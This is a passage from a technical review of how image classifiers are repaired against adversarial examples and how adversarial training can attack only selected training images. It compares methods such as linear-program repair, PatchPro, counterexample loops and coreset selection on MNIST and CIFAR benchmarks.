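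The most direct evidence comes from Chi and colleagues, who ran adversarial training with the TRADES loss alongside CARE. The training time grew with the number of repair images, and on two of the three MNIST networks clean accuracy hardly changed, so TRADES was apparently fine-tuning the existing networks on those images. The figures below are for 100 images at ε = 0.05:

| MNIST network | Repair images corrected by CARE | Repair images corrected by TRADES | Clean accuracy lost by TRADES |
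|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller fully connected | 2% | 2% | 86.8 points |
| Larger fully connected | 10% | 78% | None |
| Convolutional | 0% | 92% | 0.9 points |

Fine-tuning was far better than CARE on two networks but ruined the third network's accuracy. With 50 images instead of 100, the third network lost only 3.3 points of clean accuracy, and TRADES corrected 54% of the repair images. A larger attack budget also made fine-tuning much less effective on the larger fully connected network, where it corrected only 27% of 100 images at ε = 0.1.

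## Repairs that come with a mathematical guarantee

Fine-tuning can leave many of its own repair images misclassified, so a developer has to test the network afterwards to see whether the repair worked. Other repair methods come with a proof that the repaired network classifies certain images correctly. Some proofs cover only the exact repair images, so an attacker can produce an image outside the proof by changing one pixel slightly. Others cover every image within a given distance of each repair image, which rules out all attacks within that distance on those images but not on others.

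### A linear program for the listed images

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method guarantees the listed images. The obstacle is that each weight in a ReLU network does two jobs. One of their examples is a network with a single input, x. For positive x it outputs

−max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

The second neuron switches on at x = 1. Doubling its input weight turns it into max(0, 2x − 1), which is twice as steep but also switches on earlier, at x = 0.5. As the weight increases from 1, the neuron's output at x = 0.75 stays at zero until the weight passes 4/3, then rises. A real network has a vast number of these points where a neuron switches on, and repairing even one layer is NP-hard.

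The solution is to keep two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps its original weights and determines which neurons are on for each input. The value copy computes the output, using the activation copy's on/off pattern instead of its own. Before the repair the copies are identical, so the pair gives the same answers as the original network. The repair changes one layer of the value copy. This change can't switch any neuron on or off, so the output is a linear function of the changed weights.

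Suppose the output has to be between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where it is now −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where it is now −1. If a and b are the changes to the two neurons' input weights, the new outputs are

at x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5a

at x = 1.5: −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b.

The second neuron is off at 0.5, so b has no effect there. A linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, finds the smallest total change: a = 0.6 and b ≈ 1.13. (The full version can also change a bias, but the best solution leaves it alone.)

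For a classifier, the inequalities require the correct class's logit to be at least as high as every other logit. Zhao and Kronqvist impose nearly the same conditions, but with approximate linear cuts that they have to recompute in every round. In this method the linear form is exact, so one program is enough. If the program has no solution, then provably no change to that layer of the value copy can correct all the images, and the developer can try another layer.

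In the example, both outputs are on the edge of the allowed range, at −0.8 and −0.2. This is typical of smallest-change repairs, which change the network only as much as the conditions require. In a classifier, the correct class therefore scores only slightly higher than a wrong class on many corrected images.

Keeping two copies also roughly doubles the memory and arithmetic needed to classify an image. In 2023 Thakur and three colleagues published a successor, APRNN, that changes the network's weights but preserves its architecture. One way to keep the problem linear without a second copy is to add inequalities that prevent any neuron from switching on or off for any repair image, but this excludes repairs that require a neuron to switch.

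### Drawdown and generalisation

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on a nine-class version of SqueezeNet, an ImageNet classifier with 727,626 weights and biases. The repair set came from Natural Adversarial Examples, a collection of unaltered photographs that ImageNet classifiers often get wrong. Before repair, SqueezeNet correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary test photographs and 18.6% of those in the collection.

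The linear program and ordinary fine-tuning both corrected every listed photograph, at different costs:

| Photographs repaired | Drawdown, linear program | Drawdown, fine-tuning | Time, linear program | Time, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 8.2 to 10.2 points | 1.7 minutes | 5 to 9 minutes |
| 200 | 1.1 points | 9.6 points | 2.8 minutes | 12 to 27 minutes |
| 400 | 5.1 points | 11.1 to 13.8 points | 4.8 minutes | 34 to 69 minutes |
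| 752 | 5.3 points | 13.4 to 15.4 points | 8.5 minutes | 82 to 153 minutes |

The ranges for fine-tuning come from two batch sizes. The figures for the linear program come from the layer, out of ten, with the lowest drawdown on the test photographs, so they slightly overstate how well it performs. Trying all ten layers took over four hours for the largest repair set. Seven layers could be repaired with all 752 photographs, two provably could not, and the attempt on the other timed out. The photographs have no fault in common, so there was no generalisation to measure.

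The foggy digits do allow that measurement. They also show how a linear program can cover every amount of fog, and so infinitely many images. The repair never changes the activation copy, so neurons switch on and off at the same fog levels as before. Between two neighbouring switching points, the logits change linearly with the amount of fog, so if the classifier is right at both points, it is right everywhere between them. For 100 digits, this reduced the problem to 16,024 points.

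The earlier 46-point gain came from repairing the last layer. Repairing the middle layer instead spread slightly less and did less harm. Fine-tuning had lost 56 points on clear digits in one run, but it did much better with a learning rate one-fifth as large:

| Digits repaired | Linear program: gain on foggy images | Linear program: loss on clear images | Fine-tuning: gain on foggy images | Fine-tuning: loss on clear images |
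|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.7 points | 1.3 points | 27.5 points | 8.3 points |
| 25 | 35.5 points | 1.8 points | 51.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 38.3 points | 2.6 points | 55.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 42.9 points | 2.4 points | 60.0 points | 3.2 points |

With ten digits, the linear program was better on both measures. With 25 or more, fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate gained about 16 points more on foggy images than the linear program and lost only one or two points more on clear ones. Evidently, the smallest change that corrects the listed images is not the one that helps other images most. But the linear program doesn't need a learning rate, whereas a developer using fine-tuning can't know in advance which one will work.

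### The same repairs under a new attack

Fog doesn't adapt to the repaired network. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, a later version of their ADVREPAIR paper, tried these methods on PGD images and then attacked the repaired networks with AutoAttack. The results below are for a convolutional MNIST network repaired with 50 images at ε = 0.1, the same budget that Zhao and Kronqvist used:

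| Method | Repair images corrected | Other adversarial versions of the same digits corrected | Same digits that survive AutoAttack | Test images that survive AutoAttack | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 100% | 53% | 0% | Under 1% | 1.0 point |
| APRNN | 100% | 41% | 2% | 8.7% | 0.1 points |
| Fine-tuning with TRADES | 94% | 80% | 50% | 44.9% | 0.4 points |

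Both guarantees held, but neither made the network more robust. CARE, the neuron-level method, corrected none of the 50 images and left 8.3% of test images robust, so the unrepaired network probably scored about 8% too. APRNN scored essentially the same, and the two-copy method made the network worse.

Adding repair images reduced robustness further. At ε = 0.05, CARE again corrected nothing and left 70.6% of test images robust, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's method left 37.5% robust with 50 repair images and 4.3% with 500. A likely reason is that more conditions force larger weight changes, and an attacker can exploit large weights. The same thing happened to the two-pixel classifier, whose weights grew sevenfold when a repair satisfied all its conditions.

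Zhao and Kronqvist's method also imposes conditions on only 50 exact images, yet they reported 59% and 66% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at the same budget. Their results might differ because they change all the layers, or because they limit the loss on 60,000 clean images. But they also used a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Other repairs have failed under AutoAttack despite satisfying every condition imposed on them, so Zhao and Kronqvist's networks are worth testing with it too.

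However, if TRADES was fine-tuning on those 50 digits alone, its result supports the broader idea that 50 images can make an MNIST classifier much more robust, even under a stronger attack than Zhao and Kronqvist used. TRADES took six seconds and came with no guarantee. The gain did not carry over to CIFAR-10. With 50 images at 8/255, one network correctly classified only 4.1% of test images under AutoAttack and another 5.6%, and clean accuracy fell by 26 and 38 points.

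### Repair, verify, repeat

To guarantee correct behavior across a whole region, a repair must satisfy infinitely many conditions, as in Zhao and Kronqvist's ideal problem. The counterexample loop that Boetius and colleagues studied adds these conditions one at a time, alternating between repairing the counterexamples found so far and using a verifier to search for another. The aim of each repair is to correct all of those counterexamples while minimizing J(w), an objective such as the training loss or the size of the weight change.

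When the loop stops, the result is also the best available repair. It has the lowest J of any network that meets the listed conditions, and it meets the rest too, so no network that meets all the conditions can have a lower J. For neural networks, the result is the best only among networks with similar weights, because each repair finds just a local minimum.

An optimal verifier returns the worst counterexample in the region, the one with the lowest margin, while an early-exit verifier returns the first one it finds. PGD is a falsifier, meaning it can find counterexamples but can't prove that none exist.

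### Does the loop always stop?

Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop stops for linear models if the verifier is optimal. An ℓ∞ region is a box, and a linear function always reaches its lowest value over a box at a corner. A box has finitely many corners, and none can be a counterexample twice, because every later repair has to keep it correct. The argument also works for a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, since brightening one pixel while the rest stay fixed either never lowers the neuron's output or never raises it. The proof gives no useful limit on the running time, because the box around an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

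They also found a case in which the loop runs forever because the inputs have no upper limit. The model has one weight, θ, and the requirement is

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every number x.

J is max(0, −θ), which penalizes negative weights, so each repair avoids them. With θ = 0, the requirement fails at x = 0. Raising θ to 1 fixes that failure but creates one at x = 1, raising it to 2 moves the failure to x = 2, and so on. Setting θ to −1 would have met the requirement everywhere. Pixel values have limits, so this particular endless sequence of repairs can't happen with images.

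The loop can also run forever if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples, even for a very simple model. Suppose the output is θ − x and must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. The smallest θ that works is 1. Starting from θ = 0, an early-exit verifier might return x = 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest failure, so θ approaches 1/2 but never reaches it. An optimal verifier would return x = 1 immediately, and one repair would be enough.

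That example depends on repairs that leave no margin. If each repair raised θ to 0.0001 above the latest counterexample, the loop would end within 10,000 rounds. Similar reasoning applies to the case that Boetius and colleagues left open, an ordinary network on a bounded region, if the network's weights have fixed limits and every repair succeeds with some minimum margin. Each new counterexample must then lie at least a fixed distance from all the earlier ones, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many points spaced that far apart. But that number could be as astronomically large as in the covering argument behind Zhao and Kronqvist's theorem, so the guarantee has little practical use.

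### The loop on MNIST

The loop did terminate in experiments by Boetius and colleagues, who tested it on a convolutional MNIST network with 97% clean accuracy. Its layer sizes imply about 65,000 weights and biases and 880 ReLU neurons. They formed 50 groups of 25 training images around which the network was not robust, and repaired a fresh copy of the network for each group. A successful repair had to make the network provably correct on every image within 0.03 (nearly 8 brightness steps) per pixel of any of those 25. The time limit was three hours.

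The early-exit verifier completed all 50 repairs and the optimal verifier completed 48. The optimal verifier often needed fewer rounds, but each search took so much longer that early exit was usually faster overall. Starting with PGD and using the early-exit verifier only when PGD found nothing more was the fastest method for 70% of the groups, compared with 26% for early exit alone and none for the optimal verifier. The theoretical weakness of early-exit verifiers never appeared, perhaps because the repairs aimed for a margin of 0.0001.

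Median clean accuracy after repair was between 97.4% and 97.5%, so the guarantee barely reduced accuracy on ordinary digits. This is the most convincing region guarantee described here, because it applies to an ordinary network with no added parts. But it covers only 25 training images, at less than a third of Zhao and Kronqvist's budget, and Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that such a small requirement has no practical use. They didn't measure robust accuracy on other images, so how far these repairs generalise is unknown.

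### A separate patch for each image

Chi and colleagues' own system, PatchPro, has one small patch network for each repair image and stores the original photographs x₁, x₂ and so on. If an input lies within the budget of xᵢ, the system adds the output of patch Pᵢ to the original network's logits, N(x):

F(x) = N(x) + Pᵢ(x).

On MNIST, each patch is a single linear layer from 784 pixels to ten scores, with 7,850 weights and biases. Fifty patches have about 390,000 in total, more than twice as many as Zhao and Kronqvist's largest network.

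To train a patch, PatchPro uses a verification method called DeepPoly. For each wrong class, DeepPoly computes a linear function of the pixels that is never lower than that class's score minus the correct class's score, anywhere in the box. Suppose a 7 has two pixels, x₁ between 0.3 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.6 and 0.8, and the function for the wrong class "1" is

2x₁ − x₂ − 0.1.

Its highest value is 0.3, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.6. Since that is positive, some image in the box might be labelled "1". Training lowers the sum of these positive values over all the wrong classes. If it changes the constant from −0.1 to −0.5, the highest value becomes −0.1, and no image in the box can be labelled "1". Once the highest value is negative for every wrong class, every image in the box is proven to be labelled correctly. If training stalls, PatchPro cuts the box in half along the pixel that seems to matter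 most and works on the halves separately.

On all three MNIST networks, this gave provable repairs for up to 1,000 images at budgets up to 0.3, in under 22 minutes and with no loss of clean accuracy. The task is much easier than the counterexample loop's, so the far better results are not a fair comparison. Every image in the box around a 7 should get the label "7", so a patch could add 1,000 to the score for "7" and ignore the pixels. The proof would be valid even though the patch had learned nothing about digits. In effect, the system finds the nearest stored image and returns its label.

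Chi and colleagues' results with a shared patch fit this reading. On CIFAR-10, one patch shared by all the repair images corrected only 8% to 18% of them, while separate patches corrected 100%. A shared patch can't add a large constant to the right class when that class differs from image to image.

### How the patches extend to unseen images

For an image that isn't near any stored photograph, PatchPro gets a label from the original network and switches on every patch whose repair image has that label. If the network labels a new photograph "cat", all the cat patches add their scores. PatchPro keeps those patches on for every altered version of the photograph.

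Under this rule, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.4% for one network and 88.3% for the other, exactly equal to their clean accuracies. The figures were the same at 4/255 and 8/255, and with 50 or 1,000 repair images. The best adversarially trained models reach only about 75% at 8/255, so a result this good from 50 images needs an explanation.

The likely explanation is that the system chooses its patches from the clean photograph, before the attack. An attacker has to overcome a large bonus for the class the network gave the unaltered image. In real use, the classifier receives only the altered image. If the original network labels an altered cat "dog", the system switches on the dog patches, which would reinforce the mistake. Chi and colleagues suggest handling such inputs with a separate method that detects adversarial images and recovers their true class, but the robust accuracy would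 depend on that method, which their experiments don't include. The 93.4% is therefore not comparable with RobustBench scores, and it isn't evidence that a small repair set protects unseen images.

The guarantee for the stored photographs doesn't have this problem, because PatchPro identifies their altered versions by distance and doesn't need the clean image first.

### Limits of scale

Guarantees for exact images scale to the largest networks, because the linear program needs only one unknown per weight in the repaired layer. The SqueezeNet repair handled hundreds of photographs this way. Adversarial images were harder to repair in Chi and colleagues' tests on two CIFAR-10 networks, VGG19 and ResNet18. The two-copy method handled 200 images but ran out of time or memory with 500. On VGG19 at 8/255, its drawdown was 20 points with 50 images and 50 points with 200. APRNN could handle 1,000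 images, but clean accuracy on VGG19 fell by 82 points. After these repairs, AutoAttack still fooled both networks on every test image.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's extension to regions works for lines and flat two-dimensional slices, which is enough to cover varying amounts of fog. It can't cover every change an attacker is allowed to make, because the program would need conditions at every corner of a 784-dimensional box.

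For full boxes, the verifier limits the size of network that can be repaired. The optimal verifier sometimes ran out of time on a network with 880 hidden neurons, and Zhao and Kronqvist's small MNIST network has about 2,400. Faster methods such as DeepPoly give looser bounds as networks get deeper, and eventually the bounds are too loose to prove anything useful.

Chi and colleagues had this problem on CIFAR-10. They attached the patches near the end of the network and used a sample of PGD and FGSM images to estimate the range of internal values an attack could produce, rather than proving it. Another attack might produce values outside that range. Their abstract describes provable repairs on several high-dimensional datasets, but they acknowledge in the text that repairs based on such estimates have no proof. They used these repairs on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of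 ImageNet.

Changing the network's weights to satisfy a verifier is harder than adding patches. ART, an earlier method that changes the weights, typically corrected less than a quarter of the repair images in Chi and colleagues' MNIST tests. In the tests it finished, it lowered clean accuracy by 86 to 89 percentage points, to about the level of guessing.

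## Attacking only part of the training set

Several groups have tried to reduce the computation adversarial training requires by attacking only some of the images, without otherwise changing the training loop. Their results are relevant to small repair sets because they show how far robustness learned on some images transfers to others.

### A fixed split

Losch and colleagues fix the attacked part of the training set, A, in advance and leave the rest, B, unaltered. Training minimises the average of these losses:

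a · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y), for an image in A

b · L(w; x, y), for an image in B.

The constants a and b set how much each part counts, and both are normally 1. If A holds 5,000 images and B holds 45,000, the attacked images make up a tenth of the total. Setting a to |B|/|A|, which is 9 here, gives the two parts equal weight.

Fixing the split makes a large difference because a method that attacks a random quarter of every batch will eventually attack nearly every image. The chance that an image is never attacked in 20 passes is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, which is about 160 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. The network's robustness could then come from training on attacks against nearly all the images. With a fixed split, any robustness on the kinds of image in B must have spread from A.

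### From one class to the other nine

In the clearest test of this, Losch and colleagues attacked the training images of a single CIFAR-10 class (A) and left the other nine classes (B) unperturbed. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for each choice of A, using 7-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and tested it with AutoAttack at the same budget. Without adversarial training, robust accuracy was about 0%. Attacking only cats raised it to 37.8% on the other nine classes, and attacking only cars raised it to 17.1%.

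They repeated the experiment with half and double the budget. The figures below are robust accuracies on the nine classes in B:

| Class attacked | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58.0% | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| Dog | 35.6% | 34.9% | 14.1% |
| Bird | 55.6% | 34.3% | 9.1% |
| Truck | 29.3% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Car | 27.6% | 17.1% | 3.1% |

Robustness can spread more between dissimilar classes than between similar ones. At ε = 0.5, attacking cars gave 35% robust accuracy on trucks, while attacking cats gave 53% and attacking birds 56%. Attacking animals generally helped more than attacking vehicles, and animals are also harder for an ordinary network to classify. To classify attacked cats correctly, a network may have to give up more of its fragile patterns than it would for attacked cars, including some that it also used for trucks.

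The attacked class did better than under full adversarial training. Cars reached 94% when they were the only class attacked, compared with 85% when all classes were attacked, and cats reached 50% compared with 41%. A likely reason is that the network was trained on perturbed images of only one class, so it could treat signs of an attack as evidence for that class. Doing so would hurt the other nine classes, which makes the spread of robustness to them more impressive.

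The smallest attacked set in the study came from outside CIFAR-10. Losch and colleagues added an eleventh class of 2,500 rodent pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and attacked only those pictures during training. Robust accuracy on the ten original classes still reached 33.3%, which is good evidence that corrections can spread well beyond the images that prompted them. But the rodent set was 50 times the size of Zhao and Kronqvist's largest repair set, and training attacked its pictures anew in each of up to 200 passes, producing as many as 500,000 adversarial images.

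### How much of the data is enough

Whole classes turned out to be an inefficient choice. When Losch and colleagues instead ranked all the CIFAR-10 training images by difficulty and attacked the hardest ones, whatever their class, robust accuracy rose much faster:

| Images attacked | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, all cats | 39.0% | 91.0% |
| 5,000, hardest | 52.1% | 91.9% |
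| 10,000, hardest | 59.1% | 91.2% |
| 15,000, hardest | 63.3% | 90.5% |
| 25,000, hardest | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| 40,000, hardest | 68.7% | 89.4% |
| All 50,000 | 69.0% | 89.2% |

Attacking half the images gave 96% of the robust accuracy of full training, and attacking a tenth gave about three-quarters. On a 200-class part of ImageNet, the researchers also came close to the robustness of full training with half the data (about 112,000 photographs). With the TRADES loss, which puts more weight on stability, attacking 5,000 CIFAR-10 images gave 57.2% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell to 87.0%.

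The curve flattens early, so the second 25,000 images add almost nothing. The study has no points in the range from 50 to 5,000 images, so it doesn't show whether 50 would work nearly as well as 5,000. In the closest evidence, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 50 CIFAR-10 images and got about 5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They used an ℓ∞ budget and networks that were already trained, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that on CIFAR-10 most of the benefit disappears somewhere between a few thousand images and a few dozen.

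The loss weights also matter when the attacked part is small. In another experiment, Losch and colleagues attacked 10 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes during training, then froze the network and fitted a new classifier on top of it for CIFAR-10. When every image had the same weight, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8%. Giving the attacked and unattacked parts equal total weight raised it to 30%. This strengthens the doubt about Zhao and Kronqvist's baseline, which gave its 50 adversarial images no extra weight. Each would need a weight of 1,000 to balance CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

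### Rules for choosing the images

Losch and colleagues measure difficulty by entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over several classes:

H(x) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. An even split between two classes gives 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.056. They first train an ordinary network and average each image's entropy over all the passes. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a cat that the network confidently calls a dog counts as easy.

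The logit margin does use the label. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, draw a quarter of each batch at random, with each image's chance of selection proportional to

1 / (|margin| + a tiny constant).

A 7 with a margin of 0.2 is therefore 20 times as likely to be picked as one with a margin of 4. The formula ignores the sign, so a 7 with a margin of −4, which the network gets badly wrong, is as unlikely to be picked as one with a margin of 4. Zhao and Kronqvist's rule would put such an image first.

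Ye and colleagues also tried gradient matching. Let g(x) be the gradient of one image's loss with respect to the weights, and ḡ the average gradient over the batch. The score is the cosine of the angle between them,

g(x)·ḡ / (‖g(x)‖ ‖ḡ‖),

with negative values set to zero. This favours typical images, whose effect on the weights agrees with that of the batch as a whole.

A coreset is a small weighted set that stands in for the full data. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, look for a subset S and weights γ that minimise

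‖ Σ gᵢ over all images − Σ γⱼgⱼ over the images in S ‖,

where each gradient comes from an attacked image. If three images have gradients (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), keeping the first with weight 2 and the third with weight 1 reproduces the total exactly. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so they use greedy methods called CRAIG and GradMatch. They also have to attack the whole training set each time they choose a coreset, which they do only once every several passes.

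*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* uses a cruder method. It adds random noise of up to 60 brightness levels, or a few grid lines, to the training images and keeps those whose predicted class changes, about 30% to 40% of the data. On CIFAR-10, this cut FGSM training time from 49.7 to 25.1 hours, while robust accuracy fell only from 86.10% to 85.46%. But the paper reports no tests against PGD or AutoAttack, which can completely defeat FGSM-trained networks, so these accuracies are weak evidence of robustness.

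The newest rule, from October 2026, is the stability score in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, or AGAT. It compares the network's logits f for an image x with those for a flipped, shifted, reshaped or partly erased copy T(x):

score = ‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖ / (‖x − T(x)‖ + a tiny constant).

AGAT attacks the images with the highest scores in each batch. The argument for this is that an image with a large margin can still be easy to attack. If the margin is 10 but falls by 1,000 for each unit of change in the input, a change of 0.01 is enough to reach the boundary. The paper proves that if T(x), the transformed copy of x, is near x, then the score is at most the network's steepest rate of change near x. Most of these copies must be too far from x for the proof to apply, since flipping a photograph usually changes many pixels by far more than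 8/255. The score may still be useful, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Comparisons with random choice

A selection rule is useful only if it beats picking images at random, which requires no scoring. Losch and colleagues found that selecting by entropy did not. Random images did about as well as the hardest ones at every subset size, while the easiest ones did much worse. They suggest that variety in the attacked images matters more than closeness to the decision boundary, which would also explain why 5,000 cat images were a poor choice.

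Ye and colleagues' results and the AGAT results disagree about the margin rule. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under 40-step PGD in the first column and 50-step PGD in the second:

| Images attacked in each batch | Ye and colleagues, 25% | AGAT experiments, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.55% | 0.00% |
| All | 38.02% | 36.09% |
| Random | 30.23% | 31.95% |
| Smallest margins | 40.25% | 31.92% |
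| Gradient matching | 32.19% | Not tested |
| Highest stability scores | Not tested | 38.49% |

The margin rule beat random choice by ten points in Ye and colleagues' experiment, but it made no difference in the AGAT experiments, which averaged results over three runs.

Several details make Ye and colleagues' figures hard to rely on. Their undefended network kept 11.55% accuracy, whereas 40 steps of PGD at this budget should leave almost none, so the attack was probably weaker than it sounds. They announce tests with AutoAttack but report no results from it, and they give no error bars. On MNIST, attacking a random quarter of each batch already gave 88.98%, against 91.14% for full training and 91.25% for the margin rule, so the rule improved only slightly on random selection. Their undefended MNIST network scored 0.00%, which is implausible for a change as small as 8/255, the only budget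 they state, so they presumably used a larger one there.

AGAT's MNIST results are similar. At a budget of 0.3, AGAT reached 93.52% when attacking 20% of each batch and 93.74% when attacking 30%, compared with 93.86% for full training and about 92% for random choice. At both 20% and 30%, it beat full training on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it scored 18.74% at 30%, compared with 14.21% for full training.

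The fully trained networks in the table are a weak baseline, so beating them is less impressive. They reached only 36% to 38% robust accuracy, while *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports 56.8% for a CIFAR-10 network at its best point in training, under 10-step PGD at 8/255. More attack steps would account for a few points of the gap, but not for nearly 20. The AGAT paper's ordinary network also had just 83.46% clean accuracy, so all of the paper's networks may have had too little training. A rule that helps an undertrained network might not help a well-trained one, and nobody seems to have tested AGAT with AutoAttack.

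### Time saved

Attacking a quarter of the images with 10-step PGD should cut the number of gradient computations by about two-thirds. The measured savings are much smaller. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues' selective training took 198.53 minutes, 22% less than the 255.62 minutes for full training, although they describe this as nearly a twofold reduction.

AGAT cut training time on CIFAR-10 by 14%, from 18.73 minutes for full training to 16.13. Ordinary training took 3.25 minutes, so the attacks in full training must have taken about 15.5. A fifth of that attack time plus ordinary training would total about 6.4 minutes. Making and scoring the altered copies apparently used up most of the time saved by running fewer attacks.

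The paper also reports that AGAT took 56% less time than full training on CIFAR-100. This is odd because full training took 36.63 minutes, almost twice as long as on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same number of training images at the same size and AGAT took about 16 minutes on both. Full training on CIFAR-100 probably ran for more passes or on a busier machine.

Coresets have a better record on time, since they drop the unselected images entirely until the next selection. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network on all the images and on a GradMatch coreset of half of them. They then repeated both with half as many passes:

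| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, full length | 86.25% | 45.49% | 2,713 |
| Coreset, full length | 83.47% | 42.16% | 1,364 |
| All images, half length | 86.79% | 48.86% | 1,024 |
| Coreset, half length | 84.28% | 48.98% | 523 |

Stopping training sooner saved more time than the coreset did, and it improved robust accuracy, probably by avoiding robust overfitting. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on test images. In the 2020 study of overfitting, robust test accuracy dropped from 56.8% to 48.6% by the end of training. Once Dolatabadi and colleagues had shortened the training, the coreset halved the time again without reducing robustness, though clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

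Discarding images is more harmful than leaving them unattacked. Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, discarded a random part of CIFAR-10 early in one-step adversarial training. Discarding 20% lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.59% to 39.63%, and discarding 60% lowered it to 33.54%. In Losch and colleagues' experiments, leaving 60% of the images in training but unattacked lowered accuracy by only four points. The two studies used different norms and attacks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the network still learns something useful from unattacked images.

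Dolatabadi and colleagues got a different result when they added the unselected images back in clean form. For a smaller network, clean accuracy rose from about 80% to 84%, but robust accuracy fell from 45% to 40%. Their coreset changes during training, so an image left out of one coreset can still be attacked in a later one, and adding the clean copies may therefore have helped less.

### The dispute over hard images

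If entropy is a fair measure of difficulty, Losch and colleagues' results suggest that a developer with a limited budget should attack hard images before easy ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, come close to the opposite conclusion. They rank CIFAR-10 images by how often the network gets them wrong during training, then run adversarial training at 8/255 on different selections:

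| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| All but the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| All but the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Only the 10,000 easiest | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Only the 10,000 hardest | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Removing a fifth of the training images made the network more robust, as long as those were the hardest images. Adversarial training on the hardest images alone gave robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. Ordinary training on the same images reached 77.60% clean accuracy, so the problem is specific to adversarial training.

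Lee and colleagues argue that the network can fit hard images under attack only by memorising them. The network became almost perfectly robust on the 5,000 hardest images when they were included in training, but its robust accuracy on them was close to zero when they were left out. It was fairly robust on easy images even without having seen them. Giving the hardest 5,000 images random labels barely changed robust accuracy on the test set, which suggests the network had been learning nothing from them that helped on other images.

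The paper also proves that adding hard images lowers robust accuracy in a simple model. The proof assumes that a hard image contains no robust features, only fragile ones and a feature that helps the network memorise it. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence.

The conflict with Losch and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they varied which images to attack and kept all the others in training, while Lee and colleagues varied which images to train on. The two studies also define "hard" differently. A mislabelled photograph that the network confidently assigns to its real class has low entropy, so it counts as easy in one study. In the other, it is among the hardest because the network's answer never matches the label.

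The size of the attack matters too. Lee and colleagues found that removing hard images helped less at smaller budgets, and at 2/255 removing the hardest tenth slightly reduced robust accuracy. Losch and colleagues' main results use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which allows much less total change than 8/255 on every pixel value. When they switched to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and attacked only the hardest tenth of the images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to zero. This didn't happen when they attacked a random tenth or the easiest tenth. Smaller attack steps reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Both studies' results suggest that a small set of only the hardest images is a bad choice at 8/255, the budget they share.

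Most other work on robust overfitting also gives reasons to avoid hard images. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that largely the same images had the highest loss under attack in two different networks. Many of those images were difficult to recognise, and some may have had the wrong label. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021), training on the higher-quality half of the data produced almost no robust overfitting. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) examined several remedies for overfitting and concluded that the successful ones all avoid fitting hard adversarial images. Kaufmann and colleagues found that discarding low-loss images did the most damage on CIFAR-10. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) kept only images whose loss was fairly insensitive to changes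 in the input. With TRADES training, this gave up to 5 points more robust accuracy than other coresets.

*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports one clear exception. Removing low-loss images eliminated the overfitting, but removing high-loss images did not. The paper proposes that attacks on some images become too weak to be useful as the network becomes more robust, and that training on these weak examples causes the overfitting. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) notes that remedies based on either explanation reduce overfitting, so both kinds of image may contribute to it.

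Lee and colleagues don't recommend simply deleting hard images, because the best cut-off depends on the dataset and the budget. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy improved until they had removed about 20% of the images and then declined. Their alternative is to ask for less confidence on harder images. If s is an image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, the target probability for its correct class is

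1 − (1 − λ)s.

With λ = 0.8, the easiest image keeps a target of 1, and the hardest gets 0.8. This raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Lowering every target by the same average amount gave only 51.99%.

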